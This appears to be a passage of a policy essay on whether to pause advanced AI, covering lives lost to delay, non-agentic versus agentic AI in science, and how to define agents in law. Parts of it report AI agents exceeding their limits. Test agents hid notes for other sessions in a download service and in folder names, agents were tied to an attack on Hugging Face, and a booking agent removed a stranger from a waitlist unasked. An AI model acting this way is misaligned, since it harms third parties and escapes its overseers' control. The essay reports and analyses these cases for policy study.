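By this calculation, a starting risk of 20 per cent justifies a wait of about three years if safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. If safety work removes only one per cent a year, launching at once is better, because waiting reduces the risk too little. A starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about nine years. So even on this view, a pause as long as the one in the worked example can make sense, but only when the risk is high and safety research makes real but slow progress.

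The equation probably overstates the harm of short waits. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is lower because most people are not yet old. Using the lower rate in the equation lengthens the three-year wait to about eight years.

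The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the "single-minded focus on people alive today" in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and points out that in some cases the paper recommends an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. Bostrom introduced an online version with a warning that an overall verdict would have to consider other important factors. The paper is best read as an account of one set of interests, particularly those of the old and the sick, who have the least time to wait.

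Bostrom's analysis also contains a good argument for an exemption. If specialised or less advanced AI produced effective anti-ageing treatments, Bostrom writes, the best launch date could be considerably later, because fewer people would die while waiting. In his example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry the same risk of death as less than ten years at today's rates.

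An economic model reaches a similar conclusion. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off extinction risk a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. If AI only makes people richer, the answer is roughly 2 to 5 per cent under his standard assumptions, since each extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to between 26 and 29 per cent, because longer lives and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

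Suppose that exempt systems had already halved the death rate. With the lower rate on both sides of the comparison, the acceptable risk in Jones's model falls back to between about 1.5 and 4.5 per cent. Most of the willingness to accept the risk of dangerous AI comes from its medical benefits, so that willingness would largely disappear, but only if exempt systems delivered most of those benefits. Jones adds that many people regard a 10 per cent chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, which would lower all of these thresholds.

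### Whether a pause cuts the risk

The benefit side of the formula depends entirely on $\Delta p$, which is much harder to estimate than $b$. MIRI cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more once AI outperforms people at every task. Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent that year, and Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In the worked example, a pause would break even by removing a sixteenth of a 10 per cent risk, or a fortieth with the 60 per cent exemption.

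This test is harder to pass than it looks, because these are estimates of the whole risk rather than the part a pause would remove. If the models, the methods and the race to build AI are unchanged when a pause ends, the pause has only postponed the danger.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how slowing AI development could increase risk. Some risk builds up each month that a capable AI system is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger system. Slowing down adds to the first risk and does not by itself reduce the second, so it helps only if safety research makes good use of the extra time. The paper's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and start from a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI during 18 months of full-speed progress.

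If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety work raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later moves through the most dangerous stages faster, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. Gan warns that the benefit of the early pause could disappear if catching up faster is disproportionately dangerous. If safety research is reasonably productive, spending a year entirely on it before development resumes can reduce the probability to 8 per cent.

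These figures are also illustrative, but they are far larger than the break-even values. The one-year pause in the worked example breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0625 points, and a cut of 4.7 points would be about 75 times that. If $\Delta p$ is negative, the pause leads to more deaths both by delaying benefits and by raising the risk, and no exemption can make it worthwhile. Whether the pause produces useful safety research therefore matters far more than the exact value of $s$.

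Bostrom and MIRI disagree about when to pause. Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the halt has to come before anyone trains one. It accepts that its proposed agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", possibly for decades. Amodei has also moved towards supporting a slowdown. According to Gan, he argued in a September 2026 essay that slower capability gains could give safety work an extra year or two.

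### Delay, growing benefits and clinical trials

A pause delays cures rather than preventing them. A cancer drug that arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 still saves patients in the 2040s, but it comes too late for those who die in the 2030s. The formula therefore multiplies $b$ by the length of the pause, not by all future time.

Counting lives also gives equal weight to a child killed in a catastrophe and an 85-year-old who would have gained ten years from a new drug. If the average person has 40 years left and the average patient would gain ten, counting years instead lowers the break-even cut without an exemption from 0.625 to about 0.16 points. This correction disappears if AI makes everyone young again, because a patient who misses the cure then loses as many years as anyone killed in a catastrophe.

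Growth in the benefits has the opposite effect. If AI would have saved 5 million people in the first year and 20 per cent more in each year after that, a ten-year pause without an exemption would lead to about 130 million more deaths, and the break-even cut would rise to 1.6 points. The death toll would be higher still if medicine had to resume where it stopped, because patients after the pause would also get treatments ten years behind. Laboratory progress during the pause would reduce that lag.

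Clinical trials may limit the benefits more than a shortage of ideas does. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Amodei is more hopeful. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because small effects take huge studies to detect, and he notes that regulators approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months.

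The harm from a pause depends on whether trials only delay drugs or also limit how many can be tested. If every drug simply takes eight years to reach patients, a pause leads to just as many deaths, but eight years later. If hospitals and regulators can test only so many drugs at once, extra discoveries have to wait, and $b$ is smaller than the forecasts suggest. Limited testing capacity also raises $s$, because when a non-agentic system already produces more good candidates than anyone can test, it matters little that an agent would be faster. In that case, reforming trials during the pause might save more lives than a wider exemption would.

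The exempt systems carry some risk of their own, for instance if someone uses one to design a weapon. If they add a probability $q$ of catastrophe compared with a pause that has no exemption, the exemption is worth having on lives alone when

$$q\times N < s\times b\times T$$

In the worked example, an exemption that keeps 60 per cent of the benefits can raise risk by up to 0.375 points before it causes more deaths than it prevents. If it keeps only 10 per cent, that limit falls to about 0.06 points.

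## How much science can be done without autonomous agents

In early 2025, while warning about agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bengio told Business Insider that the AI people care about in science and medicine is not agentic. He also wanted non-agentic systems to control the agentic ones, according to Best of AI's *An AI 'godfather' is raising a red flag over AI agents* (2025). A year later, he still expected a core model with no agenda of its own to speed up scientific discovery (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, an exemption for non-agentic AI keeps nearly all the benefits that a pause would otherwise delay.

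His claim was a fair description of the best-known successes up to that point. It has since held up well in medicine but badly in mathematics.

### What predictors have achieved

Bengio and colleagues name protein folding as the best-known case of scientific progress without agents. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In a blind prediction contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory methods. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small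 drug-like molecules. Chemists and doctors are still needed, because a predicted structure doesn't show whether a drug will work in a patient.

In weather forecasting, DeepMind's GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. In 2023 it beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The centre put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025. Forecasting loses nothing under a limit on agents, because the model doesn't need to act on its predictions.

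Molecule screening works in a similar way, but the predictions are then tested in a laboratory. In 2020 a team at MIT trained a network on about 2,300 molecules that the team had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The network then ranked thousands of existing compounds, and one near the top, named halicin, killed several drug-resistant bacteria. The team also ran the network over more than 100 million other molecules and picked 23 to test, of which eight worked. By 2025 the same laboratory was using AI to design new molecules, and one of them cleared a drug-resistant skin infection in mice. In all of this work, people chose which molecules to test and ran the tests.

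These systems are all narrow, however. They show that an exemption for narrow AI would protect a lot of valuable science, but they are much weaker evidence about a general predictor like Scientist AI.

### What agents have achieved

The strongest evidence against Bengio's claim comes from pure mathematics. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. With $\sqrt{-5}$ included, for example, 6 is both $2\times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. Systems that add the square root of a negative number are called imaginary quadratic fields, and each has a "class group" that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The elements of this group that cancel out when five copies are combined form its 5-torsion subgroup. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of this subgroup is exactly 2, and that the same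 is true when 5 is replaced by any other odd prime.

Google DeepMind's agents proved the prediction for five in December 2026. Mathematicians had settled the case of three in 1971. For five, they could not even show that the average has an upper limit, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two teams of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, used an internal version of Gemini 4 and worked with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The two papers total 261 pages, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

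A week earlier, Cogentic had produced six papers in a day with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). One proves a faster method of factoring whole numbers, improving on a bound from 1992.

Mathematics suits agents because each attempt takes few resources and a proof checker can immediately determine whether a proof is correct. An agent can fail thousands of times in a morning. A non-agentic system could estimate whether an intermediate claim is true or suggest the next step, but a mathematician would have to pass each result back and forth. That might still produce the proof eventually, but it would be unlikely to produce six papers in a day.

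Software verification has the same advantage. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. For comparison, verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. A medical exemption would not protect the benefit of more secure software.

AI laboratories have a more mixed record. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. A team at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which the team had studied for about a decade. The system's top hypothesis, produced within two days, matched the team's unpublished answer. The same year, the research organisation FutureHouse used its agents, called Robin, to identify an existing glaucoma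 drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin planned the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the lab work.

A-Lab at Berkeley also ran the equipment. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent.

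The laboratory results depend less on agents than the word "agent" in the announcements implies. The co-scientist and Robin read papers, formed hypotheses and suggested tests, which are jobs Bengio wants a non-agentic system to do. The Ginkgo result would be harder to get without an agent, since few people would want to review 36,000 mixtures.

### Diagnosis in steps

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, falls between the two groups. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented the system's latest results alongside a paper in *Science*. A simulated case starts with a short description of the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a separate model reveals each finding only when the system requests it.

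*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of experts who work through the case step by step. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, one member of the panel kept a ranked list of likely diagnoses and another picked the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argued against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watched the cost, and a fifth checked the panel's work for errors.

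박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news article, that MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency-department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Its tests were estimated to cost a half to a third as much as those of existing systems.

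Microsoft had already claimed a larger lead in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), which reported a rate of up to 85 per cent, more than four times the physicians'. The newer comparison is more useful because the physicians' deficit shrank by 14 points once they could look things up. It still favours the system somewhat, because the physicians were generalists and, as TechCrunch pointed out according to 박, hospitals give cases like these to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

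In the simulation, MAI-DxO is a very limited agent because it chooses a series of actions to reach a correct diagnosis. But a doctor could get the same help one question at a time. She would ask which test would best distinguish between the likely diagnoses for its price, order that test, enter the result and ask again. This non-agentic version should be nearly as fast, because a blood test takes an hour or more and reading a recommendation takes a minute.

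An exemption can let AI keep advising doctors, but their decisions may be less accurate than the AI's own, because doctors don't always take good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

### Choosing experiments without running them

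The best measurement of whether choosing experiments can be separated from doing them comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, the "Researcher", described each experiment in words but could not write or run the code. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiment on one H100 chip and reported the results. The Researcher then designed the next experiment, and the cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

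The benchmark compares models with 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123, mostly salary, for the experts.

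Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the split had held the models back by letting Opus 4.8 write its own code and read its own logs. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The single agent did about three times as many training runs and cost roughly half as much, but it did not get better results for its computing time. The data are noisy enough that the split could have caused a loss of about 30 per cent or a gain of about 70 per cent, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

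*TasteVal* shows that good experimental choices don't depend on operating the equipment, but not that a system trained without goals, such as Scientist AI, would make them equally well. The Researcher was an agent that pursued a score for up to five days, used the internet and could cancel experiments that were going badly. The Coder was an agent too, and replacing it with a human programmer would have made every round much slower. The models had also been trained with the reinforcement learning that Bengio wants to avoid.

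Two further results are more relevant to Bengio's plan. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier runs. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that random variation permits. Scientist AI is meant to make this kind of prediction, since researchers don't need to run an experiment if they already know its result. Current models can therefore outperform experts at choosing experiments while being mediocre at predicting the results.

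The other result is that none of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was absent from the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, or any of the experts' final submissions. The models won by tuning and combining known methods. That work is useful, but it looks more like something a good adviser could suggest than a discovery that only an independent agent could make.

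Real research also lacks a clear score to optimize. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

### The case that agents win anyway

The best-known argument against relying on non-agentic AI is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Branwen uses "tool AI" for systems that only answer questions and make predictions, which is narrower than Aguirre's meaning and close to what non-agentic AI means here. Branwen argues that agents are more economically competitive and more intelligent than such systems.

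The economic argument depends on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the speed of the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, faster software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, removing the person becomes more tempting. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first the people improved the computers' play, but by around 2007 letting people choose moves mainly added mistakes.

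The intelligence argument is more surprising because it applies even if people only want good answers. A system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic somewhere on a scale of 1,000 doses. Finding the exact point takes about 1,000 tests if doses are chosen at random, but only ten if each test uses the middle dose and rules out half the remaining range. Branwen extends this to choosing training data, deciding how long to think and designing the next network. DeepMind's Go program, for instance, reached a professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

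Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. The agent can always decline to act and just answer questions. This is true of ability, but it doesn't show that an agent is as safe as a tool, because an agent that can refrain from attacking a server might still attack it.

### The reply from Scientist AI

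Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing experiments matters and argue that a predictor can do it by calculation. Their research cycle starts with a set of competing theories, each with a probability. The system looks for experiments whose results would reduce the uncertainty between those theories the most, people carry them out, and the new data change the probabilities. The expected information from an experiment $e$ is

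$$I(e)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\sum_y P(y\mid T,e)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid T,e)}{P(y\mid e,D)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible results. An experiment scores highly if the theories disagree about what will happen and each is fairly sure of its prediction.

The pharmacologist has two equally likely theories of how her compound works. An animal test would show liver damage 60 per cent of the time under one theory and never under the other, which gives about 0.40 bits of information. A cheaper test in a dish would be positive 95 per cent of the time under the first theory and 5 per cent under the second, which gives 0.71 bits. One bit would be enough to identify the right theory with certainty. The system should recommend the dish test, and it can do so without preferring either result.

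No system can score every possible experiment this way, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network to generate promising ones. They would pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory from the current set and simulate a result. They would use many such examples to train a second network to estimate an experiment's information gain. The first network would then learn to propose more informative experiments more often. All of this would happen inside the computer, and a guardrail would screen out dangerous proposals.

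A simple version of non-agentic scientific AI already works in food science. In a yogurt project described by the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), an algorithm proposed three recipes, and researchers made them and collected ratings from tasters. The algorithm uses the results so far to recommend what to try next, which it can do without making the recipes itself.

Having people run the experiments that a non-agentic system recommends answers a good part of the intelligence argument. To find a toxic dose, for example, a system that calculates which test would give the most information would recommend halving the range. Because people intervene in the world on the system's advice, this arrangement also answers the common objection that nobody can learn causes by passive observation. A predictor that tracks its own uncertainty might also avoid a weakness that Jaffe and Sherburn found in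 current models. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, while the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that.

The reply is less convincing about long projects. An experiment that reveals little by itself may be essential preparation for a later one. Recognizing this requires planning several steps ahead, which brings back some of the agency the design is meant to exclude. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a system seeking information might find ways to tamper with the source of that information, and propose to rule this out in how they frame the question. The reply also offers no way to make people work faster, so the economic argument still holds.

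### What a person at every step costs

How much a field loses without autonomous agents depends mostly on how long its experiments take. If one round of work takes time $m$ without people and a person adds time $h$, the work slows by a factor of $(m+h)/m$. The times below are only illustrative.

| Work | One round without people | Time a person adds | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a proof with an automatic checker | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 times |
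| Machine-learning experiment on one chip | 2 hours | 4 hours | 3 times |
| Diagnosis with a blood test | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 1.08 times |
| Cell-culture experiment | 2 weeks | 1 day | 1.07 times |

Without autonomous agents, mathematics, software verification and AI research would slow down most, because a computer can run and check their experiments. The table understates the slowdown because people can't work around the clock. A thousand rounds of proof search would take an agent 17 hours, but the human part alone would fill 21 eight-hour days. Clinical medicine and much of biology would slow down far less, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond anyway. Weather forecasting and protein-structure prediction wouldn't slow down at all, because they don't depend on repeated rounds of experiments.

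Biology is limited by staff as well as by speed. Amodei's virtual biologist would run many projects at once, each of which would otherwise need its own scientist. A laboratory with three technicians can follow only so many of an AI's suggestions, however good. Chemistry and materials science probably lose more without agents than the table's cell-culture row indicates, because robots can already test thousands of samples in parallel.

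People can recover some of the loss by approving experiments in batches. In the 1,000-dose example, testing one dose at a time takes ten decisions and ten tests. Testing three at a time cuts the range to a quarter of its size in each round, so it takes five decisions and 15 tests. Testing 31 at a time takes two decisions but 62 tests. A scientist can stay in charge without slowing the work much when tests are cheap and a robot can work through a fixed list. If each test uses an animal or a patient, it is better to decide after each test, and there is usually time to do so.

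Batches help much less in mathematics, where the next useful step usually depends on why the last one failed. An exemption that allowed results like DeepMind's would have to permit some kind of agent, perhaps one that can only submit proofs to a checker. But the agent would still run on a general model like Gemini 4, and someone could give that same model an internet connection.

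## Writing a test that separates agents from non-agents

To keep a proof-search system legal while stopping an agent that breaks into servers, drafters need a definition that inspectors and courts can apply to a particular system. The definition can depend on how developers trained the system, what it can do, how it behaves when researchers measure it, or how people use it. There is a decent case for each test, but each misclassifies some systems.

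### How developers trained the system

The most precise training test comes from the 2026 version of the Scientist AI design. Bengio and colleagues call training "consequence-invariant" if it depends only on a fixed dataset and the starting weights of the theories, and never on what happens after people use the predictions. This is stricter than a ban on rewards because it also restricts how developers choose between versions of a model. Developers usually save many versions and keep the best one, but under this rule they couldn't keep the one whose predictions were most accurate in use, because that would favour a model that made the world more predictable. They could still add the outcomes to a larger dataset and use it to train a later model.

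A developer can answer this test from its own records before release, and the test concerns the process that Bengio blames for unwanted goals. But a statute that simply banned reinforcement learning might ban Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues plan to train the network that proposes experiments with a method that generates candidates in proportion to a reward. A lawyer could fairly call that reinforcement learning, although the reward is a calculated information gain that nothing outside the computer affects. The statute should instead forbid rewards for effects in the world.

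Even then, a model can pass the test and still behave like an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues classed a model trained only to predict human text as having no goals, but in 2026 they wrote that such training plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. A company could also record a capable agent at work and train a new model to predict the recordings. This training would use a fixed dataset and no reward, yet the new model would probably act much like the old agent. But nearly every current chatbot would fail the test, including those that only answer questions, because developers train them on human approval.

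### How a non-agent becomes an agent

Training records also don't cover what people later build around a model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by putting it in a loop of questions and actions.

Suppose a company wants to win a contract. It writes a script that contains the goal and a record of events so far. For each of fifty possible next steps, the script queries the predictor for the probability that a skilled negotiator with that goal would take it. The script then carries out the most likely step, such as sending an email, adds the reply to the record and repeats the process.

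Every answer in this loop can be an honest probability. The question supplies the goal, the script supplies the means to act, and the record supplies the memory. The memory matters because Scientist AI isn't supposed to have any. Each query starts afresh, and identical queries get the same result, so the model has no lasting state in which to keep a goal. The script keeps that state in the record instead. Everything in the developer's safety documents about the predictor would still be true, even though the company would be running an agent.

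This can happen without bad intent. An assistant in the pharmacologist's laboratory who is tired of copying out recommendations might write a script that sends each recommended test to a robot and returns the reading. The laboratory would then have an agent, even though nobody had decided to build one.

Some of these combinations are intended. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe scaffolding that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while Scientist AI estimates the consequences before the system does anything important. If the scaffolding proposes installing a software patch, for example, Scientist AI estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. This makes the combined system safer, but it is still an agent.

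The rule has to cover the whole deployed system, including the model, the scaffolding, the tools, any stored memory and the points where a person makes a decision. Lu and Bengio write that the boundary of such a system is relative, because an agent with its own guardrails can become a component of a larger system. Anyone who connects an exempt predictor to a script that acts on its answers has therefore made a new system, and should have to show that it qualifies for the exemption.

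The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent. The European Commission, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), considers an agent to be an AI system that contains at least a general-purpose model, so legal duties can apply to the whole agent. But the Act doesn't define an agent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), legislators deliberately chose a definition of an AI system that covers "varying levels of autonomy", from systems that need confirmation for every action to those that need none. That works for a law that regulates the whole range, but an exemption for non-agents needs a cutoff within it.

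*Mind The Gap* (2026) also argues that the Act's division between the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it does not work when an agent combines parts from several sources. For an exemption, the simplest solution is probably to put the burden on whoever connects the model and the script in a loop, since that person knows what the model is for and what the script does with its answers.

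### What the system can do

A test of affordances is attractive because it is concrete. A system with no network connection can't open accounts on a public website, whatever its goals are. An inspector can also check a list of permissions without a theory of goals.

The list can be hard to compile, though. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a short program with two agents. One can search the web and the other can send email, but the search agent can hand its work to the email agent, and the two share a memory. An inspector who checked only the search agent's tools would miss that its work can lead to an email. Standard program analysis can miss this too, because programmers specify these links as settings in an agent framework, not as ordinary calls between pieces of code. Reading the settings would also show the inspector whether a person must approve each email.

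Systems can also do things that no one has listed. According to Lu and Bengio, agents in the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face had discovered by May that they could use the package-download service to leave notes for agents in other test sessions, which were supposed to be independent. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July and erased the notes, but the agents then began leaving messages in folder names. In separate tests of Anthropic's models, the instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The test for whether a system is an agent should therefore start with the developer's description but depend on what the system can actually reach.

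A strict ban on tools would exclude too much. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates agency, which depends partly on a system's tools, from autonomy, which is how far developers design the system to work without its user. In the essay, a program that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy but low agency, while an assistant with many tools that asks before using them has high agency but low autonomy. An exemption that depended only on tools would treat the assistant as the greater concern even if its user approved every step.

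### How the system behaves when measured

Lists of tools also don't show differences between two models in the same set-up. In the Anthropic tests, an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of difference directly, usually as goal-directedness.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone gives it. Their score is

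$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 17, and it builds 16, it scores 0.5. A clumsy model that does its best can score 1.

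To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, with some error each time. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build a tower than when it only had to measure, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of a model.

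This evaluation is much too weak for a statute, however. All the tasks involved a handful of simulated blocks, and the models had no extra scaffolding and are now well behind the best. Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, so a developer could influence the result with one sentence. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, while a regulator worried about loss of control would most want to know about goals that nobody gave the model.

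Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a target square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An inspector who saw only the moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals, or that the model was easily distracted.

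Arghal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the grid and some of the model's upcoming moves. They argue that assessors need this kind of internal evidence because a model may fail a task through lack of ability, and a model with bad goals may behave well when that is useful. But they tested only one fairly small model, on grids of at most 15 by 15 squares, and they write that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems.

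Another approach measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, compares a system's choices with those of an imaginary system that pursues the goal to some degree and is otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores higher than one that wanders. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Xu and Rivera, reports that the most rigorous definitions are hard to compute outside toy problems. It proposes a simpler definition, which was also tested on toy problems.

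Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Someone has to specify the goal first, and it isn't clear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or not to be hungry. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

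For now, these measurements are better suited to withdrawing an exemption than to granting one. A regulator has good reason to withdraw an exemption if a system persistently pursues a goal under test or attacks a real company to improve its score. A low score proves little, since the system may have lacked the ability, the prompt may not have led it to pursue the goal, or it may have detected the test.

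### How people use the system

Only a test based on how the system is used can distinguish a pharmacologist who asks it a question from a script that sends it the same question and acts on the answer. Lawyers are also familiar with such tests, and the EU AI Act already regulates systems partly by their intended purpose.

But a user's intention doesn't reliably predict what a system will do. Lu and Bengio recount an Australian case, reported by ABC News, in which a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list, which the man had never told it to do. He immediately told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

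The way a model is used also changes after a regulator has made its decision. A developer may sell access to thousands of customers without knowing what each has connected to the model, and if it publishes the model's weights, it may never find out. The test therefore works best on a particular installation, such as one hospital's diagnostic system, and worst on a general model at release.

### Grading autonomy

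Instead of sorting systems into two classes, a law could set a maximum level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the system helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences |
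| 4 | Approver | The system asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch and use an emergency off-switch |

The same model with the same tools can work at any level of autonomy, depending on the system's design. The essay proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which a system may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the setting. To check the level, evaluators would first run the system on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would be at level 5. Otherwise, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached that rate.

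Only level 1 looks much like non-agentic AI. At level 4, a person approves the important steps, but this may not make the agent safe, because someone who approves 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each. The essay warns of rubber-stamping and points out that an agent that can earn money with one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research would count actions instead. His 2025 paper, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that developers can remove obviously dangerous actions one by one, but nobody can be sure that thousands of harmless-looking actions are harmless in combination. Under his proposal, a developer would file a list of permitted actions, the maximum number the agent may take before a person steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If experience showed that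 sequences of 20 actions carried very low risk, a regulator could allow 21.

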